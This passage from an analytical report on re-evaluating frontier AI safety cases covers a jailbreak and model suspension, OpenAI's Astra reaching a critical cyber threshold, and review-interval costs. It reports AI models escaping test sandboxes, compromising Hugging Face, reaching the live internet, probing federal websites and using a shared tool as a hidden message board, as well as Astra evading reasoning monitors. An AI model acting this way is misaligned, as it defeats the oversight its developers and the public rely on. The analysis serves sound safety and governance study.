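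Some people may suspect a political motive because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. In June, Nextgov ran a headline about parts of the National Security Agency losing access to Mythos 5 amid that dispute.

That makes a political motive possible, but nothing in the public record links the June order to the dispute. The government lifted the order after 18 days, once it and Anthropic had worked together on the safeguards. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding", but it may have chosen a polite word because it hoped to get its models back. On the available evidence, the order seems disproportionate to the flaw, and the motive remains unknown.

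Anthropic's own estimate of the risk barely changed, because it had predicted narrow jailbreaks and one turned up. The government's estimate presumably rose, but the government hasn't explained its reasons in enough detail for anyone to say by how much. Access to the model changed far more than the evidence about its risk. Fable 5 was suspended three days after release and was unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a problem that continues after the model's return.

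Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first criterion. The government might have scored it differently, but a shared scale would have shown both sides where they disagreed.

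### How Astra became a Critical model

OpenAI reassessed Astra before anyone outside the company depended on the model. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of testing. It had rated all its earlier models High or lower.

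A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every severity level and without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It took these steps without waiting for proof, as the burden of proof in a safety case requires.

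Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI collected better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

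Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are much closer to the threshold's wording than a benchmark score is, and on September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The estimate of Astra's capability changed from "possibly Critical" to "Critical". OpenAI attributes this to more evidence but doesn't say whether it tested the same version of Astra both times, so some of the difference could come from further training.

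The response then moved in the opposite direction to the estimate. OpenAI had restricted Astra when it was unsure, and it released Astra two days after becoming sure. This is less strange than it sounds. A case for releasing Astra could no longer rest on the model being unable to do serious damage, so OpenAI argued instead that its safeguards were strong enough. The company reported these changes:

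- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.
- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, with more defenders to follow.
- Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can stop it.

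OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which weakens one of these safeguards. Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was therefore extending this kind of monitoring to its customers just as it was becoming less reliable. The company replies that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor in other tests, which makes the monitors less important but doesn't make them work better.

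The reassessment delayed Astra by several weeks and also had a downside for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse and stop it, including work unrelated to security. In software connected through the API, the task then ends.

### The August pause

OpenAI's first pause came after its models escaped from a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced this on August 18 and cited the early evidence about Astra as a second reason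 for slowing down.

OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. The break-in showed that it had misjudged the risk. OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm or pause the run (Fortune, 2026).

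OpenAI had evidence of the problem weeks before it revised its view of the risk, a longer delay than the dates of the pause suggest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission. Agents were also using a shared software tool as an improvised message board. At one point, on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

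The pause ended in stages, as projects met the new security requirements. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. It says the security work came at "great cost" and delayed its research, but gives no figure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

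### The pause from September 20 to October 1

The new controls soon failed. On September 20, a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed that its monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded.

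The first assumption failed and the second held. The monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rule gave staff to rule out a false alarm. The assumptions OpenAI quoted covered detecting a problem but not stopping it.

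OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reports differ on when the wider pause began. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* gives OpenAI's own dates, September 20 to October 1. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, dates the decision to Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Most likely, OpenAI stopped the one run on September 20 and everything else about five days later. If so, public pressure may have contributed to the wider pause, although the failed assumption was reason enough for it.

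OpenAI had promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences again. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. A new control system addresses the failed shutdown. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and it cuts the output off if the system itself goes down. OpenAI doesn't claim that its test environments are impossible to escape.

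In this case, the risk estimate and the response both changed, for a clear reason. The pause cut up to 11 days of work on OpenAI's best models, and presumably delayed some safety tests, because it covered evaluations as well as training. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

### How much a few cases can prove

These cases come from two companies over less than five months, and they became known because something dramatic happened. A company that never rechecked its models would have produced no case, and a review that found nothing wrong would probably not have made the news. So the cases can't show how often risk assessments go out of date, or whether companies usually overreact when they revise one.

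Anthropic withdrew a very widely used model at a few hours' notice, so popularity doesn't make withdrawal impossible, at least when the government orders it and customers can fall back on other models. The safety case for OpenAI's training run failed within weeks of a major security overhaul, so recent work on a safety case doesn't guarantee that its assumptions hold.

It is much harder to say whether any of the responses prevented harm, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 if it had stayed online, or what OpenAI's models would have done if training had continued. Only the Fable 5 case involved a model already on general sale, and it began with an outside report about a safeguard. No developer in these cases retested an old model with a better scaffold and found that it had become more dangerous, which would be the best test of a policy of continuous re-evaluation.

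Most of the details also come from the companies themselves. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments, so more details may emerge in court.

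## Whether the accounting evidence applies to AI

Researchers have far more data on banks and insurers than on AI developers. It is reasonable to use the finance studies for questions that are too hard to settle from a handful of AI cases, but only where the two situations work in the same way.

### Matching the terms

| In finance | For an AI model | Where the match holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
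| Recorded value | Assessed risk | Both are dated judgments that other people rely on | A bond's price can recover, but a model keeps its abilities |
| Market price | Test result | Both can contradict the record | A low score may only mean weak testing |
| Capital rule | Capability threshold | Both turn a measurement into a duty to act | Regulators count capital in dollars, and safeguards have no such unit |
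| Forced sale | Withdrawal of a model | Both are costly and hard to time well | A sale lowers the price for other owners, but a withdrawal doesn't make other models more capable |

The analogy between accounting and AI is weakest where it compares a price to a test result. If a bond's market price is $846, the bank can sell it for about that much. But a model that scores low on a hacking test may still be able to hack. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. OpenAI thinks that some tests can help rule one out. But it also holds that a high score doesn't prove that a model has reached a threshold, so it looks for other evidence, such as attacks by human experts. Unlike a new price, which is a reason to correct the books, a new score is therefore often a reason to investigate.

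A bank that is short of capital can sell assets or raise more capital. Similarly, a developer whose model crosses a threshold can withdraw the model or add safeguards, and OpenAI chose to add safeguards for Astra. But AI thresholds are much coarser than capital rules. A bank at its leverage limit has to respond to even a small recorded loss, whereas OpenAI's Governance Framework has only three tiers for hacking, so most changes in a model's score leave it in the same tier and require no response.

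### Whether developers gain from delay

The argument that a price may recover rarely helps a developer, because once somebody has shown that a model can break into a certain kind of system, the model keeps that ability for as long as its weights exist. The danger can still fall if defenders fix the flaws, and a high score may turn out to come from cheating. But an outdated estimate of a model's abilities is usually too low, while an outdated bond value can be too high or too low.

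Developers have a motive to delay retests, because a bad result may lead to expensive safeguards or lost sales. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this conflict of interest, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. This is evidence that the pressure exists, but it doesn't show how often teams give in.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers report least in areas where bad findings could damage their reputation or attract regulators, and that some kinds of reporting had declined sharply after years of consistency. These findings concern matters such as privacy and the environment. The study also mentions a shortage of good tests and staff, so reluctance to report isn't the only explanation.

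Developers can also choose which version of a model to report on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that some reports give results only for models with their safeguards on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be after a jailbreak. Like the recorded cost of a bond, these results are accurate but depend on a condition, in this case that the safeguards hold.

Outside evaluation doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of selection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that proposed exit clauses could let a developer leave an evaluation before the evaluators publish their findings. If a developer left only when the findings were bad, its record would look much like that of an insurer that sells its profitable investments and keeps its losing ones. The comparison with insurers is an inference.

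A developer could also use classification to avoid a review, by claiming the exemption for a "similarly safe" model or defining "highly capable" narrowly. This is an interpretation of the rules, not evidence that any developer has done so. Granja and colleagues had much better evidence on banks because they could count the bonds that each bank had moved. Outsiders have no comparable record of when each developer retested each model.

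Delay is also easier for a developer than for a bank. Bond prices change whether or not the bank wants them to, but a developer that doesn't run a test has no bad result to conceal. For example, only 9% of the medical AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), though cost may explain this just as well as an incentive to avoid bad news.

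On the other hand, a developer that announces a dangerous ability in a new AI model is also advertising a powerful product, whereas a bank doesn't attract depositors by announcing a loss. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the suspension of Fable 5, describes a view that the government's order had certified the model as "truly frontier". The publicity value could help explain why companies are fairly open about the dangers of new models. But it gives them no reason to look for new dangers in last year's models, whose assessments are most likely to be out of date.

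### Risk estimates without a market price

Accounting rules sort fair values into three levels according to the evidence behind them. Level 1 uses a quoted price for the same asset in an active market. Level 2 uses other data that outsiders can observe, such as the price of a similar asset. Level 3 relies on assumptions that nobody outside the company can observe, usually fed into the company's own model.

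Nothing in a safety case is as reliable as Level 1 evidence. A comparison with a rival's model on a public test is somewhat like Level 2. An estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, and how much the model would help them, is closer to Level 3. The conclusion needs both kinds of evidence, so an AI risk assessment as a whole is best compared with Level 3.

Some companies use this freedom to look financially healthier. Robinson, Smith and Valencia (2018), in *Does Managerial Opportunism Explain the Differential Pricing of Level 3 Fair Value*, found that banks close to key capital ratios reported higher unrealized gains on Level 3 assets, though less so under later accounting rules. *Strategic estimation of asset fair values* compared each insurer's valuation of a security with the consensus among all the insurers that owned it. Valuations were higher when insurers made the estimate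 themselves, and insurers with more reason to look healthy were more likely to make their own estimates. Sen and Sharma's explanation is that being able to report an inflated value helps most when prices have fallen and capital is scarce.

Hiring an outsider is only a partial safeguard. A study of American insurers from 2014 to 2017, described by CUHK Business School, found that insurers switched between outside valuers strategically, sometimes to get an objective figure and sometimes to get a higher one. An AI developer that can choose its evaluators could do the same.

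Other studies found less abuse. Glasscock, Harless and Dorminey (2017), in *The curious case of Level 3 instruments*, found minimal evidence linking Level 3 valuations to other signs that a company was manipulating its earnings. IESE Insight reports research in which companies tended to value financial assets conservatively. Discretion also has a legitimate use, because a company may know things about an asset that the market doesn't. For this reason, *Fair Value Accounting, Illiquid Assets, and Financial Stability* argues that regulators may sometimes leave the choice between Level 2 and Level 3 to the company.

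These results can all be right if most companies value their assets honestly but those close to a limit are more tempted not to. For AI, that would be a reason to scrutinize most closely a developer whose model is just below a threshold. Laux and Leuz point out that managers know more than the people checking them, so a rule strict enough to stop false excuses will also block some valid ones. They regard this as a necessary tradeoff for getting losses recorded on time.

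AI assessments are harder to check than valuations of Level 3 assets. Many insurers own the same bond, so an unusually high valuation stands out. Usually only one developer has a closed model's weights, so there is no consensus to compare its estimate with. A bond also eventually pays or defaults, whereas a low estimate of catastrophic risk is hard to test against outcomes. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the true figure is 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the developer were right and 90% likely if it were wrong, so those ten years would provide almost no evidence about which figure was correct.

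### What could make one alarm lead to another

Switching off Fable 5 didn't make any other model better at hacking, so AI has no direct equivalent of the banks' price spiral. But other kinds of feedback are possible.

Developers often rely on the same tests, so a flaw in one test can mislead all of them. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported auditing 138 of the test's problems that its o3 model often failed and finding serious faults in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could recall parts of the published solutions, and it recommended switching to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. In a later report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

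Suppose 30 of the 100 hacking exercises in the running example reject correct solutions. A model that scores 40 has then solved 40 of the 70 that work, or 57%. The trained beginners who set the 50% limit took the same exercises, so their result rises to 71% and the safety case still holds. But developers whose models got the same score and who took their 50% limit from somewhere else would now be over it. Several companies might then restrict their models in the same week.

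That would be a common shock rather than a spiral, because restricting the first model wouldn't raise the second model's corrected score. The SWE-bench tests measure ordinary programming, so they are evidence that a widely used test can be badly flawed, but not that such a flaw has ever invalidated a safety case.

If people replace a withdrawn model with a less safe one, the withdrawal could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. The best data come from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which followed 297 programmers through the Fable 5 suspension. The share of their proposed code changes that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% before the suspension to 0.9% during it. During the suspension, 74.6% named Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. But Hua tracked models through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so anyone who left for a rival would be missing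 from these figures.

*Quantitative Analysis* examined traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% at the end of June, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The zero can't be right, since the same post lists an older GLM model at about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began, and price mattered as well. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter around the time of the order, and that Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, against $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In Reuters, Chen and Soni quote an analyst who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". The suspension may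 have sent some users to GLM-5.2, but these figures don't measure how many.

Those users got weaker safeguards. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The direct effect on misuse is probably small, because ordinary programmers don't become attackers by switching to GLM-5.2, and attackers could have used it anyway. Over time, however, a careless developer with more customers has more money for its next model.

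An alarm that turns out to be false makes the next one harder to act on. Chen and Soni report that during the suspension, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". Congress pressed for looser accounting rules in much the same way in 2009. Sacks's remark shows pressure on policy, but it doesn't show that anybody relaxed a capability threshold. If somebody did, too strong a response to one warning would cause too weak a response to the next, which is the opposite of the feedback in a fire sale.

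Publishing what testers learn comes closest to creating a true spiral of re-evaluation. If evaluators build a better scaffold to retest one model and then publish it, anyone can use it to make other models more capable. Those models' safety cases then need to be reviewed again, which may produce still better scaffolds. The Singapore Consensus warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Evaluators can break this loop by reporting the score and keeping the method private, but that makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

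### The cost of each kind of mistake

A bank that misjudges a bond can lose at most what it paid for the bond, although a run may spread the damage. The harm from a missed AI catastrophe has no such limit. OpenAI defines systemic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. When the possible loss is that large, it makes more sense to act before there is proof, as OpenAI did with Astra.

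Suppose withdrawing a model for a month costs $50 million and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. Withdrawal is worth it if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that month by more than 0.5 percentage points. If attackers have good substitutes, so that withdrawal removes only a fifth of the danger, the chance without withdrawal must be above 2.5% for it to be worthwhile. A developer that would have to pay only $1 billion of the damage benefits financially only if withdrawal lowers the chance by more than 5 points. For reductions between 0.5 and 5 points, the company would lose money by making a withdrawal that benefits society, which is another reason to expect delay.

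All of these figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real probabilities well enough to tell 0.5% from 2.5%. The harm from a false alarm is easier to study. Hua found that having Fable 5 raised the share of code changes that programmers completed within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 1.4-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. That suggests losing it did these programmers little harm. The measure is crude, though, because they completed over 90% of their changes anyway and mostly approved their own work.

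False alarms can also reduce safety. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security flaws. When defenders lose such a tool, some flaws go unfixed for longer. The possibility of a catastrophe justifies acting on weaker evidence than a bank would need, but it doesn't always favour withdrawing a model over taking a smaller step.

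### Which lessons carry over

People put off recording a loss when the record would force them to act, and this finding should also apply to AI developers. The motive is similar, the estimates are harder to check, and a developer can avoid bad news just by not testing. How often developers do this is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the sizes of the gaps at banks and insurers.

The warning about overreaction applies under narrower conditions. A rule must demand an immediate, drastic response, and either several developers must rely on the same faulty evidence or users must have a less safe model to turn to. The remedy of changing the rule but not the measurement also works for AI, provided the developer can contain the danger in the meantime.

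The price spiral itself does not apply to AI, so it is a poor argument against testing released models often. The advice to hold on and wait for a recovery does not apply either, unless there is a specific reason to think the new test result is wrong.

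## How often to re-evaluate, and who should do it

A developer that reviews a safety case too rarely will miss failures, while reviewing it too often wastes money and raises false alarms. Engineers who inspect machinery face the same problem and have a simple formula for it. Nobody knows the right numbers to use for an AI model, but the formula still shows which numbers matter most.

### A formula for the interval

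*Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook, describes a unit whose failure can go unnoticed until the next check. Each check costs a fixed amount, and the loss from a failure grows until somebody finds it. A safety case can also fail unnoticed when somebody publishes a better scaffold.

Let c be the cost of one review, h the average number of failures a year, L the loss per year while a failure goes unnoticed, and T the number of years between reviews. The developer carries out 1/T reviews a year, which cost c/T. A failure at a random time lasts half an interval on average before the next review, so unnoticed failures cost hLT/2 a year. Together:

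yearly cost = c/T + hLT/2

A longer interval saves money on reviews but makes failures more expensive. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c / hL)

Suppose a review costs $2 million, the case fails once every two years on average (h = 0.5), and a failure costs $64 million for each year it goes unnoticed. These figures are hypothetical, as are the later variations on them. The cheapest interval is then about 4.2 months, with reviews and unnoticed failures together costing $11.3 million a year. Reviewing every three or six months would raise that total only to $12 million, so the exact interval matters little within that range. The total would be about $25 million with monthly reviews and $18 million with annual ones.

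Because of the square root, the interval halves only if the case fails four times as often. The failure rate can also change over time. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* lets the frequency of checks vary, so a developer could review a model more often as its safety margin shrinks. According to *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies*, finding the exact best interval requires knowing how failures are distributed over time, which AI developers don't know. They could instead use the schedule with the smallest worst-case cost, which *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also works out.

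The formula assumes that a review detects every failure. If each review had a 50% chance of detecting a given failure, the failure would last one and a half intervals on average, and the best interval would fall to about two and a half months. But more frequent reviews won't help if the reviewers use the same weak scaffold every time, because they will keep missing the same failure.

### When the harm is catastrophic

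The formula works best for losses that build up steadily, such as the cost of a leaking pipe. The $64 million could instead represent a 0.64% yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. An equally well-informed person might put the chance at 6.4%, which would cut the best interval to about six weeks. The evidence is too weak to choose between these two estimates.

Finding a leak also stops the loss, but a review a week after a catastrophe can't undo it. And the formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $64 billion the same as a certain loss of $64 million, although a society may reasonably pay much more to avoid the first.

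For the worst harms, the interval between reviews should be no longer than the time it would take somebody to exploit an unnoticed failure, whatever the reviews cost. If even a few days would be too long, no schedule of reviews is enough, and the developer needs a wider safety margin or safeguards that work even if nobody notices the failure. This applies especially to open-weight models, which the developer can't recall.

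### The cost of false alarms

Reviewers can also conclude that a case has failed when it hasn't. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of this error, and the developer responds by withdrawing the model at a cost of $120 million. False alarms then add an average of $6 million to the $2 million cost of each review. This raises c to $8 million and doubles the best interval to about 8.5 months.

More frequent reviews raise the chance of a false alarm. If each review independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46% with monthly reviews (1 − 0.95^12) and about 10% with two reviews.

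Small tests make false alarms more likely. In the earlier example, the developer ran 30 hacking exercises a month and raised an alarm if the model solved more than 40% of them. With 30 new exercises each month, a model that would solve 30% in the long run has about an 8% chance of exceeding the limit by luck in any given month, and a 65% chance of doing so at least once in a year. With 100 exercises, the monthly chance falls to about 1%.

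These calculations assume that false alarms happen independently. But a broken test may set off a false alarm every month until somebody fixes it.

### How to respond to an alarm

The developer could raise the limit so that chance alone rarely sets off an alarm. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% with monthly reviews, each review's false-alarm rate could be only about 0.4%. But a higher limit also delays the response to a real increase. If a model's score is rising by 5 points a month, raising the limit by 10 points delays the alarm by two months.

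A confirmatory test is usually better. If a second, independent test also has a 5% false-alarm rate, the two will both give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time. Suppose the second test costs another $2 million, takes three weeks and always detects a real failure. Each review then costs $2.4 million on average, including false alarms, and the best interval returns to about 4.6 months. The total yearly cost falls from $22.6 million to $14.2 million, which includes a delay cost of $3.7 million for each real failure.

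The second test needs different people or a different scaffold, because the same people using the same scaffold could easily repeat their mistake. If an unnoticed failure cost more than about $2 billion a year, waiting three weeks for a second test would cost more than the false alarms the test prevented.

A developer can also set separate limits for tightening and relaxing safeguards. With a single limit of 40%, a model whose true score is 40% would exceed the limit in about half of all tests, and its safeguards would keep changing. The developer could instead tighten them when a result is above 40% and relax them only after two results in a row below 30%. This wouldn't delay tightening, but the tighter safeguards would stay in place for at least two more tests after the danger has fallen, which is inconvenient for legitimate users.

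Graded responses reduce the cost of each false alarm. For the hacking example, the rules might be:

| Result | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40% on the monthly test | Closer monitoring, tool access for known customers only, and a full test | Restrictions within a day; full test within three weeks |
| 40–50% on the full test | Keep the restrictions and repair the safety case | One month |
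| More than 50% on the full test | Stronger safeguards, or withdrawal | Immediately |

If the restrictions during the full test cost $4 million instead of $120 million, a 5% false-alarm rate adds an average of only $0.2 million to the cost of each review. OpenAI similarly restricted Astra while experts were still testing it. But the mild restrictions may not contain a real problem, or the developer may leave them in place indefinitely to avoid a harder decision. So if the full test isn't finished by its deadline, the developer should have to move to the next step automatically.

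### What an evaluation costs

Automated tests are fairly cheap to run once. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 in fees to run one agent on eight benchmarks. The cost rises quickly with harder tasks, stronger models and repeated runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) omitted Claude Opus 4.1 from one web-browsing test because running it would have cost about $20,000.

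*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many such tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates the cost of outside audits, which also cover safeguards and how the company is run, but its estimates come with "very high uncertainty".

| Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One agent on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| One agent on PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 research papers | $9,500 |
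| Nine models on nine tests, once each | $40,000 |
| The same, eight times each | $320,000 |
| Limited audit, from several weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Deeper audit over several months | $1 million or more |
| Audit with continuous access | Several million dollars a year |

Most of the automated tests in the table measure ordinary usefulness, and tests of dangerous abilities can cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that building a harder hacking test would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. The example's estimate of $2 million for a review is therefore plausible, though for some models it could easily be several times too high or too low.

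There is less data on expert labour. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, compares models with 71 attempts by human experts. Each attempt was limited to eight hours, so the experts worked for up to 568 hours in total. Evaluators can reuse such human results for later models, so retesting takes less expert labour than building the test.

For large developers, time is probably scarcer than money. Even $12 million a year is only 2.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, the smallest that the state laws treat as a large developer. But some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and that they have to share a connection with a usage limit. Universities and non-profits are short of both time and money. One GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

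### Cheap tests between full reviews

Suppose the developer in the example adds a monthly test that costs $50,000 and detects 60% of the ways the case can fail. Full reviews then only have to find the other 40%, and the best interval between them grows from 4.2 to 6.7 months. If the monthly test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and each false alarm leads to an extra full review, the total cost is about $9.8 million a year, compared with $11.3 million for full reviews alone. The developer also discovers most failures within a month.

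This depends on the cheap test being good enough. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, 100 hacking exercises with ten attempts each would cost roughly $10,000. Cutting the computing budget to save more money can hide the abilities the test is meant to measure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the estimated length of hacking tasks the best models could complete rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones. A low-budget test could therefore miss more of what new models can do each year, even if evaluators never changed it.

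Using fewer questions also reduces the cost of re-evaluation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes methods that cut the cost of simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the largest reduction is only a factor of two to three and a half. A safety case also usually depends on whether a model is above or below a limit, which a correct ranking doesn't show.

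The monthly test should run the same way each time, to detect changes, and have a limit well below the one for the full review. Occasionally, the developer should run it with a large budget to check that the usual runs aren't missing much. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which would make this easier.

An expensive test can also help predict what attackers will later be able to afford. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At the slowest rate, an attack that takes $9,000 of computing power today would cost $1,000 in a year and about $110 in two. If a full review finds that a model can do something dangerous at a price few attackers would pay, the developer can plan the next review around how quickly that price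 is likely to fall.

### When to bring a review forward

Fixed review dates prevent a developer from putting reviews off, and triggers let it respond to events between those dates. The same reasoning about costs can help the developer decide whether an event justifies an early review. Suppose somebody publishes a scaffold that has a 20% chance of breaking the safety case, and the next review is three months away. Waiting would cost an average of $3.2 million (20% of three months' losses at $64 million a year), so a $2 million review is worth doing now. If the next review is two weeks away, waiting would cost an average of about $0.5 million, so the developer can keep to the schedule. A $50,000 test is worth running in both cases.

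*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes combining the methods according to how fast things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. New releases and serious incidents would trigger additional reviews, and automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as a deployed system's settings. Each finding would come with a list of its assumptions and would lapse when an important one no longer held. This is sensible, though somebody would still have to test for new scaffolds.

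### Who should carry out the review

The best review interval depends on whose losses are counted. In the original example, if a developer expects to bear only a tenth of the loss from a failure, its best interval is 13 months, compared with 4.2 months for society as a whole. A developer that honestly minimised its own costs would therefore review too rarely. This is a reason for someone else to set the maximum interval, even if the developer does much of the testing.

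**Developers** have the best access, including to the weights, the logs, versions of the model without safeguards, and the engineers who built it. They can start a test the day a new scaffold appears. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents outside assessment as a complement to this internal work and says the mix depends partly on how close a model is to a capability threshold. The obvious weakness of relying on developers is that a bad result costs them money.

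**Paid auditors** are less tied to the launch schedule, but they need the developer's cooperation and often its business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that companies invite or pay outside evaluators and control the terms either way. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side".

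*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and, for the more demanding audits, payment by someone other than the company. It cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so AI auditors could easily become dependent in the same way.

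Limited access also weakens the audit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs miss some risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, so that a developer can't restrict them once evaluators start following up on a worrying result.

An auditor can be financially independent and still make the same mistakes as the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) discusses auditors that use AI models. If the developer and the auditor each miss 10% of faults independently, they both miss 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same model, the share they both miss rises to 5.5%.

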